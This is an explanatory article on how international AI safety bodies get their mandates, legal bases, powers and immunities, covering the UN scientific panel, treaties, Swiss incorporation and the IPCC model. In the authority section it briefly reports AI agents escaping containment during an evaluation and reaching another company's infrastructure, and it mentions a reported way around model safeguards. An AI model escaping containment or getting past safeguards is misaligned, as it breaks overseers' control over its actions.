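# Mandates and Legal Authority of International AI Safety Bodies

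## What a mandate is, and which bodies are in question

International AI safety bodies are panels, networks and organisations that study, test or set standards for advanced AI on behalf of more than one country. Nearly all were created after November 2023, when the British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. So far they have produced reports, test methods and meetings. None of them can order a company to hold back a model or a government to admit inspectors.

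Political leaders now want an institution with more reach. In September 2026, Finland and Norway gathered 22 leaders behind *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification (checking, by inspection or technical means, that a state or company follows a rule) and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea. Two months later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

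Neither appeal created a new body. The Call for Control sets no thresholds and founds no agency, as the Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, and a Secretary-General can propose a framework but cannot adopt one for the member states. The gap between these requests and the existing bodies is partly a matter of political will and partly a legal one. The legal part concerns who gave a body its tasks, in what kind of document, and with what authority over others.

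### The existing bodies

The United Nations has two bodies devoted to AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) brings experts together to assess how the technology is changing people's lives. The General Assembly, in which all 193 member states sit, established the UN Panel by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, according to the Panel's website. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations describes as a platform where governments and others discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*.

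Two more bodies grew out of the AI summits that began at Bletchley. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The British government commissioned it after the Bletchley summit, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links government institutes that test AI models. It was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it originated in a statement of intent that ten countries and the European Union signed in Seoul in May 2024.

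The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU, has produced a framework convention on AI. This type of treaty sets out principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties for later. The Council of Europe says the convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention is not itself a body, but its parties would meet in a standing conference once it is in force.

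China has sponsored a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it first proposed in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Twenty-nine countries, among them Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), so the many descriptions that still treat it as a proposal are out of date. However, most agreements of this kind take effect only after a number of signatories have ratified them.

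| Body | Created by | Instrument | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | UN General Assembly | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Preliminary report in July 2026; brief on loss of human control in September 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN General Assembly | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | First meeting in July 2026; next due in May 2027 |
| Safety Report | British government, as summit host | Commission after the Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Second edition published in February 2026 |
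| Network | Ten countries and the EU | Statement of intent, Seoul, May 2024 | Active under its new name |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Council of Europe | Treaty, open for signature since September 2024 | Not in force in September 2026; one ratification of the five it needs |
| WAICO | 29 founding countries | Founding agreement, July 2026 | Signed |

### Mandate and legal basis

A mandate is the set of tasks that states or a parent organisation have formally assigned to a body. It is multilateral when many states assign the tasks jointly, by treaty or through a decision of an intergovernmental organisation. The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue have multilateral mandates. The Safety Report does not, because a single host government commissioned it, albeit with support from other countries. The Network does not have one either. Although several governments founded it together, they did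 so through a statement of intent, which is neither a treaty nor a decision of an intergovernmental organisation.

In November 2026 the signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, recognised the role that the Network can play in making evaluation methods and results more comparable across countries. This recognition may help the member institutes when they ask for money at home, but it assigns the Network no task.

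A mandate also defines what a body should leave to others. On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security, held a meeting on AI at which Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal, complains that the Council's mandate excluded most of the subject, including jobs, inequality and discrimination. Many Council members had themselves said that their work should not encroach on that of other UN agencies. The official's description is fair, but a security council that leaves labour markets to others is arguably doing what its founders intended. The official's stronger complaint is that responsibility for AI is spread over so many agencies that no one is in charge.

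The legal basis of a body is the instrument on which it rests, such as a treaty, a resolution, a joint statement or a national law. It should be distinguished from the mandate because bodies that do similar work can rest on very different instruments. The UN Panel and the Safety Report both review the science of AI, and Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, also co-chairs the Panel. But only the General Assembly can rewrite the resolution behind the Panel, while a change in UK policy could leave the Safety Report without its original sponsor. A resolution is more secure but also harder to change. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both UN bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the only scheduled chance to review the two and perhaps strengthen them comes in 2027 or 2028. Member states may still table a new resolution at any time.

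Some instruments also give a body legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name, for example to sign contracts or employ staff. WAICO's founding agreement describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, a form that normally brings legal personality once the agreement takes effect. The UN Panel works within the UN, which already has legal personality and can contract on the Panel's behalf. The Network has no such parent organisation, so if its members want to hire a laboratory for a joint test, one of the institutes or its government has to sign the contract.

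### Authority, influence and legitimacy

Authority is the power to make decisions that others must follow. In June 2026, for example, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update reports in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. None of the six bodies in the table can issue such an order.

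A few weeks later, the UN Panel could only advise when it faced an incident of its own to assess. In July, AI agents escaped containment during an OpenAI evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update reports that the Panel counted the incident among the clearest signs so far of how people could lose control of AI systems. Governments may well have listened, but an advisory panel cannot demand a company's records or make it change its procedures. The Panel has a mandate but no authority, so it relies on influence, the effect of advice and reputation. The Safety Report also relies on influence, and has neither authority nor a multilateral mandate. Nighat Dad, who has served on a UN expert body on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the "brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and with the few governments on whose territory they operate.

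A body can also have authority without a specific mandate for AI. The UN Charter requires member states to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council is the one UN organ that could, in principle, impose obligations on every country. The Council took briefings on AI at its September meeting. Any binding decision would need all five permanent members, including the United States and China, to agree or abstain.

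Legitimacy is the belief of states and the public that a body is entitled to do its work, so it varies with the audience. The UN's broad membership recommends it to many smaller states but does little for its standing with the US government. Friederike Schüür, a researcher at Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, defended the UN to Stokel-Walker, saying that no other forum brings together so wide a range of countries. In the same article, Oweke thought that any UN role beyond convening discussions would depend on persuading the US government to value the organisation, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

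A body can also have the legal power to act and still fail to convince the people its decisions would affect that it is legitimate. The Security Council has more legal power than any other international body, but the essay in IPS Journal attacks the legitimacy of its AI meeting because, apart from the representatives of member countries, no one from the Global South or civil society spoke, and no women did.

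### Binding texts, non-binding texts and money

A binding instrument, in practice a treaty, creates legal obligations for the states that accept it. A non-binding instrument, such as a declaration or a joint statement, records an intention, and a government that departs from it may damage its reputation but breaks no law. General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations to states, but they bind the UN's own bodies, so a resolution is enough to create a panel.

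The binding route is slow. The Council of Europe opened its convention for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed it, among others. Signing expresses support, but a signatory becomes a party only by ratifying, which often requires a vote in parliament. The Council of Europe announced that the European Union ratified on 15 May 2026. In September it was still the only one to have done so, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In the meantime, the law of treaties obliges signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's object and purpose.

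The Paris Declaration moved much faster. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026. Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, put the count at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Companies could sign because the declaration is not a treaty. It uses the word "commit" throughout, but CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that it lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Macron has argued that access to markets should depend on agreement to its principles. If governments adopted that idea, the principles would gain force, but only through the national or European laws that set the condition, and the legislatures that passed those laws could repeal them.

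A treaty does not always produce a strong body. Even with the convention in force, its Conference of the Parties would interpret the text, monitor how states apply it and, over time, perhaps build shared expectations, but it would not be a court and could not impose sanctions. Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh classes the convention as "expressive hard law", meaning that it is formally a treaty but for now serves mostly as a signal.

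Funding is similarly either assessed or voluntary. Assessed contributions are payments that member states owe under a fixed scale, as they do for the UN's regular budget. Donors choose whether to make voluntary contributions, often for a stated purpose. The Bridgetown summit ended with an appeal for voluntary funding, which asked governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South but did not oblige them to.

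### What a body needs from others

Whatever its legal form, an international AI body depends on three kinds of commitment. States can give it their consent to be bound, information about incidents and dangerous capabilities, and access to models, facilities and people. Some of these are much more demanding than others. In Paris, the signatories saw value in strengthening existing incident reporting, but went no further than "exploring whether" a new cooperation mechanism would help. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices. A signatory could honour both promises without giving an outside body anything new.

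Funders can give money, and the terms matter as much as the sum, including how many years the funding lasts, which tasks it covers, and how much say the funder has over the results. Experts give time and reputation. A scientist who joins a panel loses months of research and puts her name to conclusions that governments may weaken or ignore. Guterres has encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier AI companies and AI safety institutes, to engage with the UN Panel, as WAM reported in *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). He can offer them little more than encouragement, and the companies have so far been hard to persuade to take part. Oweke complains that they call on governments to act together on AI safety but don't participate meaningfully when the UN discusses it.

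On one view, an explicit multilateral mandate has to come first, because states, funders and experts will hold back until one exists. The essay in IPS Journal recommends that governments instead start from what an AI body needs to do and give it the expertise and budget to do it, without holding out for an ideal institutional design. The two views partly overlap, because deciding what a body has to do is much of the work of writing its mandate. The remaining dispute is whether many states must formally agree to those tasks before states will share information, funders will provide money and experts will take part.

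## How an international body gets legal existence and powers

States can set up an AI body in five main ways. They can conclude a treaty, pass a resolution in an organisation they already belong to, give an existing agency a new task, issue a joint political statement, or register the body under one country's law. The choice determines who has to agree, how long the process takes, what the body can do and who can close it.

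### Treaties

Each founding state has to ratify a treaty separately. The World Health Organization (WHO) got through this stage fairly quickly. Once drafted, its constitution, which is a treaty, opened for signature on 22 July 1946 and entered into force 20 months later, on 7 April 1948. The Council of Europe's AI convention was still not in force after two years.

A treaty takes time, but it can give a body almost any power its parties will accept, including inspection and binding decisions. It can also give the body legal personality. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, described founding treaties as creating "new subjects of law endowed with a certain autonomy".

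A state can usually withdraw from an international organisation's founding treaty, but the organisation continues without that state. To close the organisation, the parties have to follow the treaty's rules or agree among themselves. The members of the League of Nations voted to dissolve it in April 1946, after the UN had replaced it.

### Resolutions and new tasks for existing agencies

An organisation can also create a new body inside itself. The UN Charter allows the General Assembly to set up subsidiary organs, and the Assembly used this power to create the UN Panel through resolution 79/325. A majority of the states voting is normally enough, so no single government can block the decision. Negotiations may take months, but the resolution needs no ratification. The Assembly can close the organ by a later resolution.

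The new organ shares the UN's legal personality and immunities, as well as the limits on its parent organ's powers. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice explained that the Charter requires member states to "accept and carry out" the decisions of the Security Council, whereas the General Assembly normally only makes recommendations to them. Even if the Assembly voted unanimously to demand access to frontier models, no state would have a legal duty to provide it. Such a resolution could help a rule of customary law to form, but only if states then followed it in practice and came to regard it as law.

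Alternatively, states can give the work to an agency that already has staff, offices and immunities. The agency's governing body may be able to assign the task in a single session, and can withdraw it by a later vote. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for governing AI, finds that strong trends push states to adapt existing institutions instead of founding new ones. The proposals it collects include changing the mandates of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, and of an AI research centre linked to UNESCO.

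This shortcut works only if the task fits the agency's constitution. Otherwise, the members have to amend the constitution, which can be nearly as slow as a new treaty. An amendment at WHO needs a two-thirds vote in its assembly and then acceptance by two-thirds of the member states.

### Political statements and national incorporation

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, began with a series of political statements. The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors gave its predecessor a mandate in February 1999. G20 leaders broadened that mandate in April 2009 and endorsed a charter that September, less than six months later. These steps required agreement only from the governments and institutions taking part.

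The charter, which the Financial Stability Board (2012) later restated, creates no legal rights or obligations. FSB members still commit to applying international financial standards and undergoing regular peer reviews, and the FSB reports on how well they do so. This gives it influence over finance ministries that care about their reputation. The early FSB had no legal personality, so it depended on a host, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. A body of this kind ends when its members stop taking part, without any legal act.

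In 2011 the G20 leaders asked for a more enduring arrangement for the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB considered becoming a treaty-based organisation but rejected the idea "at this juncture", according to its *Report to the G20 Los Cabos Summit on Strengthening FSB Capacity* (2012). It chose to become an association under Swiss law instead. The leaders endorsed the plan in June 2012, and the association was established on 28 January 2013, as the FSB announced in *FSB Plenary meets in Zürich, Switzerland* (2013). Under Article 60 of the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), a non-commercial association acquires legal personality as soon as its written articles make clear that it intends to exist as a corporate body.

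Incorporation let the FSB hold assets and make contracts, but it changed little for the members. Under the current articles of association, which the Financial Stability Board (2025) adopted in Madrid, the Plenary of all members decides by consensus and can dissolve the association. Any member may leave at any time. Policy decisions are still not binding, and no decision of the association can override a member's own laws, so the FSB gained no authority over finance ministries. An AI body that registered in Switzerland would likewise have no authority over AI companies.

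The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which finances health programmes, became a Swiss foundation in 2002 so that it could work "quickly, flexibly and innovatively", according to its *Headquarters Agreement signed with Swiss Government* (2004). Unlike an association, which consists of members, a foundation consists of assets. It is created by "the endowment of assets for a particular purpose" (Article 80 of the Swiss civil code, as translated on droit-bilingue.ch). The founders have to agree on the purpose and provide the money, and a board then runs the foundation within that purpose and under Swiss law.

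A foundation is also harder to close than an association, which its members can dissolve at a single meeting. The Graduate Institute's *IHEID Statutes* (2019), which govern a university foundation in Geneva, illustrate the usual obstacles. The board can dissolve the foundation only on grounds that the civil code recognises, with three-quarters of its votes and the consent of a supervisory authority. The remaining assets go to an institution with a similar purpose, and the founders cannot take them back. This is an advantage for an AI body whose sponsors may change their minds after an election, but the founders may be stuck with a purpose that no longer suits the technology.

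### Powers that members give, and powers that follow from them

International organisations lack the general competence to act that states have. An organisation has attributed powers, which are those its members gave it in its founding treaty. Because no treaty can foresee every situation, courts also recognise implied powers, which the treaty does not mention but the organisation needs to do its work. Two opinions of the International Court of Justice show how far implied powers reach.

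The 1949 opinion followed the murder of Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem in September 1948. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to one of its agents, a question the Charter did not answer directly. The International Court of Justice first found that the UN had international legal personality, because the Charter had given it organs and special tasks and had obliged the members to assist it. The Court then reasoned that the UN could not function if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together whenever it suffered harm. It concluded that the UN must have those powers that belong to it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

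The judges held unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, and by eleven votes to four that it could also claim for the victim's. The majority reasoned that an agent who has to rely on his own government for protection may not feel free to act against its wishes. An AI inspector from a country with a large AI industry could face the same problem.

The Court also found that the UN's fifty founding members could create a legal person that non-members had to accept, because they represented the vast majority of the international community. It is uncertain whether a smaller group could do the same. The 29 founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization, for example, are far from a majority of states, so an outside government could argue that it need not recognise the organisation's legal personality. Even the UN, with its wide recognition, is "certainly not a super-state", according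 to the International Court of Justice's summary of the opinion.

In 1996, the International Court of Justice clarified the limits of an international body's powers. Three years earlier, WHO's assembly had voted to ask the Court whether using nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given their effects on health and the environment. A UN agency may only ask the Court questions that arise within the scope of its activities. The Court examined the 22 functions in WHO's constitution and found that none covered this question. WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take preventive measures, but those effects would be the same whether or not using the weapons was lawful, so WHO did not need an answer to do its job.

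The Court based this conclusion on the "principle of speciality", under which states give an organisation powers to promote particular common interests, and those interests limit its powers. It accepted that organisations also have implied powers, but found that ruling on the legality of weapons was not a necessary part of protecting public health. The Charter had also left disarmament and the use of force to the UN itself, and an agency could not enter that field merely because certain weapons affected its objectives.

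Supporters of the request pointed out that the assembly had passed the resolution with the required majority. The Court replied that a correct vote cannot validate a decision outside the organisation's powers. It also found no established practice showing that the members had agreed to read the constitution more broadly. On the same day, the Court answered a similar question from the General Assembly, which shows that the problem with the first request was the body that made it.

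States were divided over the case. According to *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*, some held that organisations have only the tasks set out in their founding documents and the implied powers absolutely necessary to carry them out. The Court's test is slightly less strict, but it still gives an AI body less room to claim implied powers than its supporters might hope for. If a treaty told a body to evaluate dangerous capabilities, the powers to hire testers, rent computing capacity and keep results secret could be implied fairly easily. A power to enter a company's premises or halt a training run would be much harder to imply, because it would place new duties on states and companies. Founders who want such powers should write them into the treaty.

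A body may exceed its powers for years before a court says so, if one ever does. Each organ must initially judge its own competence, and there is no general procedure for challenging its decision. Governments that consider a task unlawful are more likely to withhold money or cooperation.

### Immunities and headquarters agreements

Privileges and immunities protect a body, its staff and its files from national courts, taxes and searches. UN bodies have them under a 1946 convention that most member states have joined. Other organisations have to obtain them from each country where they need protection, starting with the host country, which usually grants them in a headquarters agreement.

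The Global Fund shows how long this can take. It was already supporting 300 programmes in 130 countries when it signed its headquarters agreement with Switzerland in December 2004. In Article 1, the Swiss government recognised the Fund's international legal personality, but only for the purposes of the agreement. Congress had passed a law in January 2004 that allowed the US government to treat the Fund like an international organisation to which the United States belongs. That law is now a section of the US Code, *Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria* (2020).

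Elsewhere the Fund had to persuade governments one by one. In December 2009 the board of the Global Fund (2009) recommended that states either grant immunities through their own legislation or join a multilateral agreement drawn up for the purpose. The agreement required ten ratifications and took effect only in April 2019, when Senegal became the tenth state to ratify it. The Global Fund (2019) announced that it then had protection in 14 countries. A later report to the board of the Global Fund lists about 30, still a small part of the territory where it has worked. The FSB avoided most of this effort by operating under the BIS's headquarters agreement. It planned to consider after about five years whether it needed its own agreement.

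For an AI body, immunity matters most for its files. A body that tests unreleased models might hold their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), unpublished results, or instructions for getting round a model's safeguards. Without immunity, a competitor in a lawsuit could ask a court to order the body to hand over its records. The police could search its servers, and the host government might use its security laws to obtain copies of its files. If the host agrees that the body's files are inviolable, it promises not to allow any of this.

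The promise binds only the countries that have made it, so a copy on a cloud server in a third country may have no protection. Immunity also does not prevent hacking or carelessness by employees. The immunity that protects the body from a competitor's legal action also protects it from legal action by the company that supplied the data if that data leaks, unless the body waives its immunity or has agreed to arbitration. A cautious company would probably want both protected files and an independent tribunal to hear its claims. It might also insist that testers work on the company's premises, so that the body never holds the model.

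### Testing a model in another country

Suppose a company has trained a powerful model but not yet released it, and an international body based in another country wants to test the model for dangerous capabilities. The table shows how the body's powers would depend on its legal basis. If an existing agency had received the task, its constitution would determine its powers, much as a new treaty would.

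| Legal basis | Can the body demand access? | Who protects the trade secrets? | Who is liable for a leak? | What if the company refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Yes, through the company's home state, if the treaty provides for it and that state is a party | The body, under the treaty's confidentiality rules and its immunities | Whoever the treaty names; it may exempt the body | The home state has to enforce its own law |
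| General Assembly resolution | No | The UN, under a contract and its immunities | The UN, normally through arbitration | The body can report the refusal |
| Joint political statement | No | The national institute that signs the contract, under its own country's law | That institute or its government | The home state may act if its own law allows |
| Incorporation under national law | No | The body, under a contract and the law that applies to it | The body, up to the value of its assets | The body can only publicise the refusal |

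Even a strong treaty would normally bind the company only through its home state, which would have to pass a law allowing a national regulator to order the company to admit the testers and fine it if it refused. If the state failed to do this, it would breach the treaty, and the other parties could start a dispute procedure or suspend benefits under the treaty, but they could not send the testers in themselves. If the home state had never joined, the treaty would give the body no claim to access, however many other countries had ratified it.

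The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into private chemical plants, so it needed rules to protect commercial secrets. Its confidentiality annex provides for disciplinary measures against staff who leak, and the head of the organisation that implements the convention can waive their immunity in serious cases. But the annex exempts the organisation from liability for breaches by its staff. AI companies would study such a clause before they supported a similar treaty.

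A UN body created by resolution would have to ask an AI company for access. If the company agreed, the UN could sign a contract with it and keep the results in files that are inviolable in every state that has joined the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. The company could not normally sue the UN in a national court, but the convention requires the UN to provide some means of settling contract disputes, and UN contracts usually provide for arbitration.

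If the body rested only on a joint statement, one of its members would have to sign agreements on its behalf. The choice of member would matter a great deal, because countries differ in what they exempt from freedom-of-information requests and in how easily a company can sue a public institute. The one advantage of this arrangement is that the body can benefit from a power it lacks if the signing institute belongs to the company's home state and that state's law already lets officials demand access. The institute would still need permission to share the results abroad.

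An incorporated body could sign the contract itself, and without a headquarters agreement it would be the easiest of the four to sue, but a claim against it might be worth little. The Financial Stability Board's articles limit the association's liability to its assets, and its members are not responsible for its debts. An AI body with similar articles could hardly compensate a company for the loss of a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so the company might ask for insurance, or for a guarantee from the governments behind the body.

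### What the Security Council could order

Once the UN Security Council had determined, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, that a situation threatened international peace, it could oblige every UN member to make its companies submit certain models for testing, or to stop supplying chips to a particular developer. It could also set up an inspectorate. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council required Iraq to admit inspectors who searched for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

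Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004 is the closest precedent for a general rule about private actors. It requires all states to adopt laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. Some governments objected at the time that the Council was acting as a world legislature, which the Charter had not designed it to be. A resolution on frontier AI would meet the same objection, probably more strongly, because most uses of the technology are lawful and commercially valuable.

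The Council's orders are addressed to states, so they would affect a company only through national law. An order needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it, even when the measures are directed at that member. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, observed that computing power and safety expertise were concentrated in a few companies, mostly in the United States. China also has leading developers. As permanent members, both countries could veto an order to open their companies' laboratories.

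Hausenloy and Dennis concluded that a UN institution for AI should concentrate on norms and consensus instead of technical regulation, partly because the UN has limited technical capacity. A Council resolution would not remedy that. A binding order also does not guarantee compliance. Iraq had a clear legal duty to cooperate with the inspectors but obstructed them repeatedly until they left in December 1998.

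## A body created by UN resolution: the scientific panel on AI

The UN's scientific panel on AI went from a recommendation to a legal mandate in eleven months. In September 2024 the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary expert group that Guterres had convened, called for a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Later that month the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that included the decision to create both the Panel and the Global Dialogue.

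The Compact left the details to later negotiations, which Spain and Costa Rica led. Governments were still negotiating the Panel's form and function in May 2025, according to *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). On 26 August, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

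Negotiators gradually extended the non-military limit during the talks. A June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when it described the Compact. The next draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, and by 17 July the text applied it to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. The final resolution has the same wording.

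This rules out a report on autonomous weapons, for instance, but the line is hard to draw because AI has both civilian and military uses. Bengio told the General Assembly in June 2026 that the Panel had left out purely military applications but intended to cover AI-assisted cyberattacks, because criminals and terrorists could launch them too (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, an automatically generated record).

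### What resolution 79/325 asks for

Under the UN General Assembly resolution, the Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Their main task is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They publish one summary report a year, and thematic briefs when they think it necessary. They may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The resolution gives them no right to see unpublished information.

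The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For instance, the Panel can write that safeguards are falling behind AI capabilities, but it cannot tell governments to license developers. Some governments want more. At the June briefing, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, asked whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". India, a member of the bloc, wanted the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate. Bengio replied that the Panel does not make recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it.

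The Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year, and the Dialogue's co-chairs then summarize the discussion. In 2027 they will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, to inform a review of the Global Digital Compact. No government has to respond to the Panel's findings in this process. The Panel's own co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear member states' views, which do not bind the Panel.

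When the General Assembly reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, it "may" also decide whether the Panel's terms of reference continue. That is well before the first members' terms end in February 2029. The resolution sets no expiry date, so the Panel would probably carry on if the Assembly took no decision. However, a government that wanted to close it could argue that the word "continuation" implies that a new decision is needed.

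The resolution leaves out many of the rules a scientific body needs to work. It does not specify how members make decisions, who reviews their drafts, who approves the final report or how members should record disagreement. It also has no rule on whether members can serve a second term or who replaces a member who resigns. Candidates and members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, though it expects donors' voluntary contributions to be public.

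### The appointment of the members

Under the resolution, the Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly then appoints. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are not eligible. Governments can nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must give these nominations "due consideration", but no country has a reserved seat.

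Guterres presented his list on 4 February 2026. His technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said that expertise in AI was the main criterion and that geography and gender balance also counted, according to Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026). The list contained 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities, with two people each from China, Germany and the United States.

On 12 February, the General Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States had requested a recorded vote. The Assembly made two appointments to a UN inspection body that day without a vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against the Panel appointments, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not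 vote. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She invoked sovereignty and said that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She was objecting to the Panel's existence, although the United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote less than six months earlier. Her reference to regulation also described the Panel poorly, because it has no power to regulate anything.

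Ukraine's reason was different. Its representative supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee. He saw the nominee's links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, as a potential conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject one person and accept the other 39. The UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation for Paraguay's and Tunisia's votes.

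US opposition had no legal effect on the appointments, and both Americans on the list joined the Panel. It may have more effect in practice, because American companies develop many of the leading models and the Panel can only ask them for information. A US government that considers the Panel illegitimate has little reason to encourage those companies to cooperate.

### The dispute over independence from governments

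Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the scientists. Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc of developing countries, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. By his account, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel on administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating its experts. Countries of the global North, he writes, "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

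Most developing countries have no frontier AI company and few evaluators of their own, so a formal link to the Panel would have given them some say over which questions it studied. Northern governments feared that states would use such a link to soften unwelcome findings. Oweke thinks both extremes are dangerous, because heavy government involvement damages scientific credibility and complete isolation makes the findings irrelevant to policymakers.

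The two sides agreed more easily on protection from technology companies, which fund much AI research. They also wanted to limit the involvement of the UN's own agencies. According to Oweke, these agencies compete for mandates and donors and sometimes interpret procedural rules to suit themselves. Member states therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support. They also declined to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, though that office now coordinates it.

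Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted what Oweke calls a "vague resolution out of political expediency", which left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure. This gave the global North most of what it wanted, since no government body directs the Panel's work. Developing countries secured balanced geographic representation, a co-chair from a developing country and the regular briefings in the General Assembly.

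The omission also put pressure on the members, who had four months from their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, to agree on working methods and produce a report. At that meeting they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. On the day of the appointments, the British representative had urged the members to agree on their own procedures for drafting reports, using evidence and handling disagreement, and to publish those procedures.

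### The alternative: governments in the room

The IPCC, the advisory body's model, gives governments a much larger role than the AI panel does. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December. Its members are governments, which meet in a plenary. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, has a similar structure.

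An IPCC report begins with an outline that the plenary approves. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of elected scientists selects the authors. The authors assess the literature and write several drafts. Outside experts comment first, and then experts and governments both comment in a later round. At the end, governments review the summary for policymakers line by line and must reach consensus on each sentence. The authors are present and can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. The plenary accepts the chapters as a whole, without rewriting them.

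| | IPCC | IPBES | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments | Governments | 40 individuals |
| Who makes the rules of procedure | Plenary of governments | Plenary of governments | The Panel itself |
| Who decides what a report covers | Plenary of governments | Plenary of governments | The Panel, within its mandate |
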